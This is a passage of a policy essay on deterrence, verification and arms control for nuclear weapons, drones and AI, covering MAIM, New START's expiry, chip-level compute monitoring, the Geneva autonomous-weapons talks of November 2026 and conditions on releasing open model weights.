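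*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that espionage against AI companies is fairly easy, since spies may need only a flaw in an employee's phone or in workplace messaging software. A state could also threaten sabotage to demand inspections, which developers would have an incentive to accept. In a response to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja called deterrence the best available option. That may be right if the alternatives are an unrestrained race and a treaty that nobody can check, but being the best option does not make the threat reliable.

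The target's nuclear weapons are perhaps the largest obstacle to bombing a data centre in China or the United States. The attacking government would have to expect retaliation, possibly nuclear, so it would take this risk only if it feared the AI project more than a nuclear war. How much it has to fear from the project depends on whether its own nuclear weapons would still protect it if the project succeeded.

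### Whether nuclear forces would survive advances in AI

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think that states will probably still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons as AI advances. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways a state could escape retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, disable the communications that leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that remained.

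Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. The oceans are vast and noisy, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and navies design their boats to be silent. Nuclear submarines are so difficult to detect that they have collided with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that pick up wakes on the surface. But it would need enormous numbers of sensors, some in waters the adversary controls. The adversary could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

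An attacker also has to find nearly everything at once. Russia has 198 mobile land-based launchers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 14 per cent chance of destroying them all. On average, two would survive, with up to six warheads between them. A single missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

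Missile defence would have to be almost as good. The same table assigns about 2,000 warheads to Russia's land-based and submarine missiles. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of them and defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, about ten warheads would still get through, each several times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The weak point in the calculation for mobile launchers is its assumption of independence. If AI broke into the network that tracks the launchers, it might locate all of them at once, and the attacker's chance of complete success could be close to its chance of breaking in. A president would still have to believe the result, which the attacker could not test without starting the war. Lalwani asks whether a leader would trust an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

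Small arsenals are more vulnerable. Britain can launch nuclear weapons only from submarines and normally keeps one at sea, so an enemy that found it could greatly weaken Britain's deterrent. The US Navy had a temporary advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union still had land-based missiles, so even that advantage did not make a first strike safe.

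Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on rivals having time to respond. Both accept that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion, because a leading state might find a new way to locate or disable nuclear weapons before anyone built a countermeasure. If progress is slower, their argument is convincing for the United States, Russia and increasingly China. It also weakens the case for MAIM, because a state whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike has less reason to attack a rival's data centres. AI would give the rival wealth and military advantages but would not protect it from retaliation.

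### Deterrence between states alongside undeterred groups

Nuclear powers have long deterred each other while failing to deter some other attackers. Al-Qaeda attacked the United States in 2001, militants have repeatedly attacked India, and Ukraine struck Russia's bombers. These attacks left each victim still able to destroy another state, so they gave its nuclear-armed rivals no reason to think they could now attack it safely. On present evidence, armed groups with drones and released AI cannot remove that ability either.

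Even if relations between nuclear-armed governments stay steady, a growing number of smaller actors could cause deterrence to fail by testing it more often. As an invented example, suppose each serious provocation between two nuclear powers has one chance in a thousand of ending in nuclear war. With two provocations a year, the risk over a decade is about 2 per cent. With 20 a year, it is about 18 per cent, although deterrence works just as well in each crisis.

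A nuclear stalemate may also fail to keep smaller conflicts small. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* argues that it does not limit them, and that low-level aggression between nuclear-armed states raises the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation. The paper relies on fictional scenarios, but its argument is consistent with the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, which went further than in 2019.

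Governments can lower the risk in each crisis even if they can't reduce the number of provocations. Schelling recommended in 1960 that the United States and the Soviet Union prepare ways to tell each other that an accident had happened and that neither was treating it as an attack. He also wanted them to agree beforehand on a joint schedule for standing down from high alert, because whichever side relaxed first would be exposed. The two countries set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

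## What can be monitored in nuclear arsenals, drones and AI

Governments would need deterrence less if they could find dangerous weapons before anyone used them. They have often managed this with nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and plants that are hard to hide. Drones need neither, and an AI model depends on scarce, visible equipment during training but much less afterwards.

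### What makes nuclear weapons countable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants for signs of weapons work, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need to make a bomb, including losses in manufacture.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
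| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Some physicists think a skilled designer would need less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

Inspectors check plant records, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running. Measurement alone would not be enough at the largest plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error.

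Monitoring nuclear material depends on inspectors having access to it. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or about ten and a half significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, Iran restricted inspections, and for months the agency could not verify where the material was.

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on material because the last steps in building a weapon are much harder to see. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, whereas making the material usually takes large plants or gives off detectable traces. Even so, the IAEA missed most of Iraq's secret programme before 1991. It later gained wider inspection powers, but only in states that accept them.

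A nuclear test is also hard to hide. A worldwide network monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. But a state with a simple design may not need a test, as the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested one.

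### New START and its expiry

Missiles, submarines and bombers are few and large enough for rivals to count. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and a total of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). It also limited each country to 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

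Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with an identifying number for each, and could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could keep covered. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, which are small and easy to move.

New START inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, Washington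 wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two were not holding talks. On 20 October the Kremlin called the lack of any treaty "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. In mid-November China was still reluctant to join negotiations, citing its much smaller arsenal.

The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each. Many could carry three, and a satellite image of the silo would look the same either way.

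### The same questions about drones and AI

| | What is scarce | What outsiders can see | How military and civilian versions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Large plants, tests, silos, submarines | Little, until a state diverts the material |
| Small drones | Very little | Large factories, and attacks | Sometimes only by the explosive or the software |
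| Training a leading AI model | Advanced chips and electricity | Data centres and chip factories | Hardly at all |
| Running a released AI model | Hardware, for the largest models only | Very little | Hardly at all |

Large drone programmes are far easier to detect than small ones. A state that wanted a million attack drones would need factories, suppliers and storage, which foreign intelligence services would probably notice. An armed group that wants 25 can buy the parts in small orders that look like a hobbyist's. Monitoring is therefore most useful against states building large arsenals, which are also the easiest attackers to threaten with retaliation.

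### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* why states have managed to control some weapons but not others. Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, so they ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors need to look closely if the uses look alike, but a close look also reveals unrelated military and commercial secrets if the technology is widely used.

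| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects for control, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Possible with limited inspection, as with warships | A "dead zone", as with drones and cyber weapons |

Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is separate from most of what a country wants to hide. When West Germany discussed inspections in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industry secrets, but they did not mention any risk to the rest of the country's defences. Inspecting a drone factory could reveal much more, because many other products use the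 same parts and production methods.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked for inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans dropped the demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits on missiles. By contrast, Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian drones as easy to tell apart until 2006 and hard after that, as cheap civilian models spread.

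Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, dividing some by period to make 29 cases. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biological weapons produced a treaty, and that treaty has no verification system. This fits the theory, but five cases is a small sample, and one of them is motor vehicles, which few governments can have wanted to limit. The theory also has trouble explaining chemical weapons. They get the same ratings as modern biological weapons, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, a small military role and a large civilian one. Yet the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections, so wide civilian use does not by itself rule out control.

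They expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". That seems too sweeping if it includes training, which takes place in a small number of very large buildings. The claim is more convincing for AI inside weapons, because an inspector would have to examine software that also reveals how the weapon fights.

### Why inspectors can't see autonomy

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points for missiles. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and few are likely to give them up. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would allow remotely operated drones, which can be physically identical to autonomous ones. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) notes that in some cases, turning one into the other could be as simple as throwing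 a software switch.

Inspecting the software would not solve the problem even if an army allowed it, because the army could load a different version soon after the inspectors left (Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). Altmann and Gubrud therefore propose a five-step system for checking, after each attack, whether a person ordered it.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, along with codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
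2. A computer reduces this record to a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A sealed device stores the hash with the time of the command. The device is called a "glass box" because its design is public. A second one on the weapon stores the hash and the time of firing, which has to be later than the command.
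4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the organisation can ask for a record and compute its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

The organisation could check attacks at random or when it had reason for suspicion, such as a swarm splitting into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks, but he says the method still needs development and testing.

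A matching hash shows that a record is unchanged, but the record could have been false from the start. An army could also have an operator approve every target the software suggested, and the record would show a human command each time. The scheme is even harder to apply to a drone that jamming has cut off from its pilot, because the drone's last steps happen without a link. The organisation can ask about an attack only if it hears of it, so a state could use unregistered drones and deny owning them.

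In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose backing up the records with routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases. They expect national intelligence to reveal any forbidden programme large enough to be a strategic threat. This is reasonable for an army preparing thousands of autonomous weapons, because it would need to test them extensively.

The scheme does almost nothing about armed groups, because it relies on parties that want to prove they are complying. A cartel, for example, has no reason to install a glass box. At best, records from participating states might help investigators rule those states out after an unclaimed attack.

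### Chips and data centres

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Training a leading model may occupy tens of thousands of these chips for months, in a data centre that can draw hundreds of megawatts. Satellite images can show the centre's cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its chips are computing.

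*Part III* of a series on AI hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to build monitoring into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof casing with a second processor that could verify what the chip had done. A government might then confirm, without seeing a rival's model, that the rival had kept to an agreed limit on training. An international body would oversee production and keep registers of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

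Rival governments would have to trust the second processor, but they might fear it has a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One answer is to use two processors, each designed and made by a different bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 had been tampered with. The system is therefore much better at detecting the large-scale cheating needed to train a model than the theft of a finished model. Aarne and Petrie accept that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and they expect small amounts of unregistered computing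 to remain available.

Those small amounts are enough to run many released models, some on a single graphics card. A register of every machine able to run them would have to include machines owned by universities, ordinary businesses and people who play video games. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so monitoring the training of closed models would not keep their capabilities out of reach for long unless it also affected what developers released.

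Even the limits on training would need regular revision if training a model with a given capability keeps requiring less computation. Governments would have to monitor more and more buildings or accept that they could no longer detect the training of such a model.

### AI that hides bombs and AI that finds them

AI could also affect the monitoring of nuclear weapons. It might help a state design equipment and hide a secret programme, or help inspectors search satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog model this as a race between two scores. *P* measures how well a state can conceal a programme and starts at 20. *D* measures how well others can detect one and starts at 50. The chance of detection is

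0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (*P* − *D*))).

In the formula, the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent, because something may always give a programme away. If concealment goes from ten points behind detection to ten points ahead, the chance falls from 98 to 12 per cent, so the results depend mostly on when *P* overtakes *D*.

Allison and Herzog consider three rates of AI progress, in which *P* at first doubles every 36, 25 or seven months and then levels off towards 120. Detection improves in steps, by five points in year 3 and four in year 7. In their "moonshot" alternative, governments invest early, and detection gains 12, ten and ten points in years 1, 3 and 6. States attempt a secret programme once every 20 years on average. In another variation, up to four times as many try once concealment is far ahead of detection.

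The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Moonshot | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 16% | 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

In the transformative case with ordinary detection, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months. For the remaining 8.9 years, nine attempts in ten escape detection. At 0.05 attempts a year, the expected number of undetected programmes is about 0.4 (0.05 × 8.9 × 0.9), which gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one. The moonshot hardly helps because it delays the point at which concealment overtakes detection by only about four months.

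Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the question, not as a forecast. Their rate of attempts has some basis in history, since it is close to the rate at which the world has discovered new secret programmes since 1991. The two scores have no such basis, because nobody has a unit for measuring concealment. The transformative case bases its rate of change on the recent progress of AI models, but doubling a model's ability at long tasks does not halve the visibility of an enrichment plant.

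Several assumptions also favour concealment. Faster AI raises *P* more quickly, while *D* rises by the same fixed steps at every speed, even though inspectors could use the same AI. The ceiling of 120 is meant to represent limits on materials, but *D* never rises above 82, even with the moonshot. Concealment will therefore always outpace detection if AI progresses quickly enough. The case for early investment in detection is more robust because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In any case, the model is about states that could make their own fissile material, which no armed group can do.

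### Watching everyone

If one person could destroy a city with ordinary materials, governments would have to watch people as well as inspect factories and data centres. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a possible system in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the AI detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the video and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

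He does not recommend building such a system now. He argues that it might be the only protection if somebody discovered a technology as dangerous as "easy nukes", and that governments could not set it up overnight. He also acknowledges that a despot could use it to stay in power permanently.

False alarms would be common even if the AI were very accurate. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are preparing an attack, and the system flags 99 per cent of them but also flags one innocent person in 100,000 each day. It would then raise about 80,000 false alarms a day. Ten thousand officers could review them if each took an hour, so the scheme might be workable. But officers would watch some 29 million recordings of innocent people a year, many made in private homes, and the AI would analyse everything else that everyone did.

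Alarms from a surveillance system can lead to mass internment. In Xinjiang, in western China, the police use a system that combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to pick out suspicious people. According to a leaked government bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week in June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Human Rights Watch found that the system treated using too much electricity as suspicious.

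A worldwide version would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands, because the people running it would know about any attempt to organise against them. Bostrom wants both AI and people to watch the officers, but whoever controls those overseers could end the oversight. The system would also need nearly every government to take part, since attackers could otherwise prepare in a country that stayed out.

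Whether the surveillance could ever be worthwhile depends on how deadly the attacks it is meant to prevent are. It clearly isn't worthwhile for attacks that kill ten people, because it would cost over a trillion dollars a year and put everyone's freedom at risk to prevent a small share of the world's violence. But if any of thousands of people could use a weapon to kill millions, refusing the surveillance might lead to more deaths than a tyranny would cause. No such weapon exists, and a government that wanted the surveillance for other reasons could easily exaggerate how close one was.

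## Arms control for weapons that non-state groups can build

Inspectors and satellites are useful only if governments have agreed on rules for them to check. The most important nuclear rules come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the bomb in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised not to give them to anyone, including other governments and terrorist groups.

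### The nuclear bargain

The treaty suited a technology that few countries could sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year, seven supplier governments began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. They accounted for most of the world's trade in nuclear equipment, so a customer they all refused had few other suppliers.

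Possible buyers were also few, perhaps several dozen governments with enough money and engineers. Most wanted something the suppliers could withhold, such as reactors, fuel or military protection. A government that signed could usually keep its promise, because hardly anyone could build a bomb on its territory without its help.

Disputes about disarmament have strained the bargain. The treaty's latest review conference ended without consensus in May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, as did the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Members without nuclear weapons still benefit from their neighbours' restraint, which is probably one reason most of them stay in the treaty.

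A similar bargain over small drones would offer buyers much less, and few would accept inspections in return for technology they can already buy. One Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the world's consumer drones, so a few governments could in principle control the sale of finished ones. But motors, cameras and flight controllers come from many small manufacturers, and hobbyists give away flight software.

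Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat three contrasts that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, the product is digital, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz limit their own proposals to state armed forces. Treaties can restrain armed groups only through governments, which can limit their own production and sales and police the people on their territory.

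### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the UN's expert group agreed on possible elements of an instrument. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and two other campaigning organisations, urged the convention's review conference to give diplomats one year to turn these elements into binding law.

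At the conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, the convention's 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not decide whether it will be binding. The expert group will develop it and recommend a legal form, according to A News. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

News reports differ on how much was achieved. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the outcome as the opening of formal negotiations. The Associated Press story *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV, describes it as two more years of discussion.

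Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding instrument. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent much of the final night arguing over a few words.

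The Associated Press reports that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing such weapons. The United States raised a broader objection in 2025, when it voted against a separate United Nations resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before. Its delegation said the resolution could be a first step towards global governance of the technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

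The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. It also noted that, the month before, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee) had voted to call for negotiations on an instrument.

Large majorities voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. A United Nations press release recorded 164 votes in favor in 2023, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 161 in 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 in 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Mali and Niger, where armed groups now use drones against the army, were among the five countries that voted against the 2023 resolution.

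The resolutions are not binding, and some governments that vote for an instrument may not want a binding one. This may explain part of the gap between the 163 states in New York and the 100 or so in Geneva, though many UN members also don't belong to the convention.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider negotiating elsewhere, without the consensus rule. Governments that wanted to ban landmines did this after the convention's members failed to agree on a ban in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they had a treaty by the end of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

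A treaty agreed by either route would apply directly only to states. But the UN human rights office warned before the conference that unless states banned autonomous weapons aimed at people, the weapons could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council already requires governments to keep some weapons away from non-state groups. It imposed this requirement after A. Q. Khan's network showed that private traders could supply much of a nuclear weapons programme. The network arranged for centrifuge parts to be made in Malaysia and was shipping them to Libya when Western governments intercepted the cargo in October 2003.

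Six months later, the council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard the relevant materials and control exports. This applies even to states that have not joined the treaties on those weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack shows why national laws matter. In late 1994, Japanese police found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound, but making sarin was not a crime in Japan. Parliament outlawed it in April 1995, a month after the cult had released the gas on the Tokyo subway.

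More than 180 states have reported to the Security Council on how they carry out Resolution 1540. Their laws and enforcement vary greatly, and a state that does little faces no automatic penalty. No armed group has carried out a nuclear attack, either before or after the resolution was adopted in 2004, so the absence of attacks since then is hard to credit to the resolution.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covers uncrewed vehicles only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it doesn't cover a quadcopter carrying a grenade. The council could adopt a similar resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States can each veto one, but they might accept it more readily than a treaty, because it could restrict armed groups without restricting the two countries' own forces.

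### Export controls on drones and parts

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement among exporters. Seven governments founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members normally refuse to sell missiles or drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, but each government makes its own export decisions.

The regime has had mixed results. It helped American diplomats end Argentina's Condor missile programme in the early 1990s, but Iran, North Korea and Pakistan all built long-range missiles. China is not a member and has sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules so it could export more large drones.

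Small drones are far below the main limit, since a typical quadcopter carries a few kilograms for several kilometres. But the regime's list includes smaller drones with spray tanks of more than 20 litres, because they could spread chemical or biological agents.

Other controls cover drone parts, which are much harder to track. In January 2023 CNN reported a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that 40 of 52 parts taken from an Iranian Shahed drone appeared to come from American companies, despite decades of American sanctions on Iran. China has restricted exports of some drones and parts since 2023, but Chinese parts have remained common in drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

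Even leaky controls can make parts more expensive and delay deliveries, though mostly for large buyers.

### Promises by armed groups

Armed groups cannot sign treaties, but since 2000 Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has invited them to sign a "deed of commitment" that bans anti-personnel mines and allows outsiders to check compliance. More than 50 groups have signed, including the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed about 20,000 mines from its stocks after signing.

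Groups that want international recognition or need local support have a reason to sign a deed and comply with it, but neither motive applies to Islamic State. A deed on autonomous weapons would probably attract the same kind of group as the deed on mines. It could therefore reduce harm to civilians in some civil wars, but would do little to restrain the groups most willing to kill civilians in large numbers.

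Geneva Call also needs governments' permission to talk to groups that they regard as terrorists. To check whether groups keep their promises, it relies heavily on the groups' own reports, along with local organisations and occasional visits. It can punish a group that breaks its promise only by publicising the breach.

### Limits on civilian drones

In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell concedes that there is no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of autonomous weapons or to stop the software from spreading. He expects the death toll of attacks with small numbers of these weapons to rise from tens to hundreds. His proposals are meant to keep non-state groups from turning civilian products into very large numbers of weapons.

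Russell wants drone manufacturers to check their customers' identities, program drones to stay out of certain areas (geofencing) and fit them with hardware switches that can disable them. Intelligence services would look for bulk purchases of parts and for hidden assembly lines. Military drones with human pilots would have no connection between the on-board processor and the firing circuit, which would make them much harder to convert into autonomous weapons.

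He cites American limits on how much uranium a person may own. The same idea could work for drones because it affects large buyers far more than small ones. Suppose sellers had to report anyone who bought more than 50 drones. A group that wanted 10,000 would need at least 200 buyers to avoid being reported. If each buyer independently had a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, the chance that all 200 would escape notice would be about 2 per cent. A group that wanted 25 drones would need only one buyer.

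The group could avoid the rule by buying in countries that don't apply it or by ordering parts. Sellers would also report many innocent customers, since companies already fly more than 3,000 drones at once in light shows. Still, customer checks on bulk sales look like the most practical of Russell's measures, because they hardly affect ordinary users.

Geofencing has a poor record. In 2017 DJI blocked its drones from flying over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was dropping explosives from consumer drones, but other firms sold ways around such restrictions. In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights near American airports and other sensitive sites, and it now only warns pilots. Drones that people build from parts may have no geofence.

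Kill switches could also disable drones that people need for their own defence. Ukrainian volunteers bought large numbers of consumer drones for the army after the Russian invasion of 2022. If each drone had contained a remote kill switch, the manufacturer, its government or a hacker might have grounded them.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The ban that the Red Cross wants would still let states use autonomous weapons against missiles and drones, subject to restrictions. It would affect terrorists mainly by limiting mass production, because a black market is unlikely to have 100,000 small autonomous weapons if armies never order them.

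Russell argues that restricting civilian drones is pointless if manufacturers sell autonomous weapons to non-state groups directly. His example, the Turkish Kargu drone in Libya, is weak because the forces that reportedly used it were fighting for a government, although many belonged to militias.

The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* lists capture, smuggling and domestic development as ways autonomous weapons can spread. Its example is a future American fighter jet, but armed groups can also use all three routes. A ban would leave these groups less to capture or smuggle. It would do little to stop them from building their own weapons. The article calls building a simple one "almost trivial" and mentions online instructions for autonomous paintball guns. Reliable weapons that work in bad weather and recognise partly hidden targets are much harder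 to build.

The article opposes treating all autonomous weapons alike. It suggests that the United States might encourage the spread of systems that protect infrastructure against drones, and perhaps share reliable weapons with states that would otherwise use unreliable ones. Spreading the drone defenses would be compatible with the Red Cross's proposed ban, but sharing weapons that target people would not.

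A country that fears invasion may also want autonomous weapons to stop enemy infantry, particularly if its army is small. Landmines serve a similar purpose, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might lose members for the same reason.

States could also evade the ban. An army could use a weapon that attacks any truck, which will usually kill the driver, and claim that it targets only vehicles. If the weapon recognises targets with a camera, a software update might be enough to make it target people. The ban would work best against weapons that have no plausible use except against people, such as drones with charges too small to damage a vehicle.

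### Conditions on releasing AI models

Governments could require an independent test before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. If the test showed that the model substantially helped novices make a biological weapon, for example, the developer could offer it only through its own servers until defences were ready.

Such a rule would apply to few organisations for now, because there are only a few leading AI developers, most of them in the United States and China, just as there were few nuclear exporters in the 1970s. Their number will grow if training costs keep falling. A rule that added a year to a six-month lag would triple the time available to build defences. This would work only if every government with a leading developer enforced the rule, since one release is enough to spread the capability.

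There are also good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study open models in detail, small companies can adapt them without depending on a larger company, and defenders can use them when a closed model refuses, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighed such benefits in July 2024 and advised against restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

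A California bill in the same year would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators limited the requirement to copies that the developer still controlled. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. Because developers cannot shut down copies that others hold, any condition on open models has to apply before release.

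It is hard to choose which test result should block a model's release, because even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left unclear whether mid-2025 models helped novices. A strict standard might keep many harmless models private, while a standard that required proof of danger might block dangerous ones too late. Delaying only the most capable models for a few months, with a fixed review date, would restrict openness less than a permanent ban and still give defenders some time.

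### Whether a treaty is useless if terrorists ignore it

Terrorists will not obey a ban on autonomous weapons, but they have ignored other weapons treaties too. Such treaties can still be useful, as the conventions on chemical weapons (in force since 1997) and anti-personnel mines (since 1999) show.

| | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 193 states | About 160 states |
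| Production | Members had to destroy or convert their factories | More than 50 countries once made mines; about a dozen still do or reserve the right to |
| Stockpiles | Members destroyed all 72,000 tonnes they had declared, finishing in 2023 | Members destroyed more than 55 million mines |
| Use by states | Syria repeatedly broke the convention after joining | Russia and Myanmar, which never joined, use mines heavily |
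| Use by armed groups | Islamic State used chlorine and homemade mustard agent | Groups in several countries lay mines, many of them homemade |

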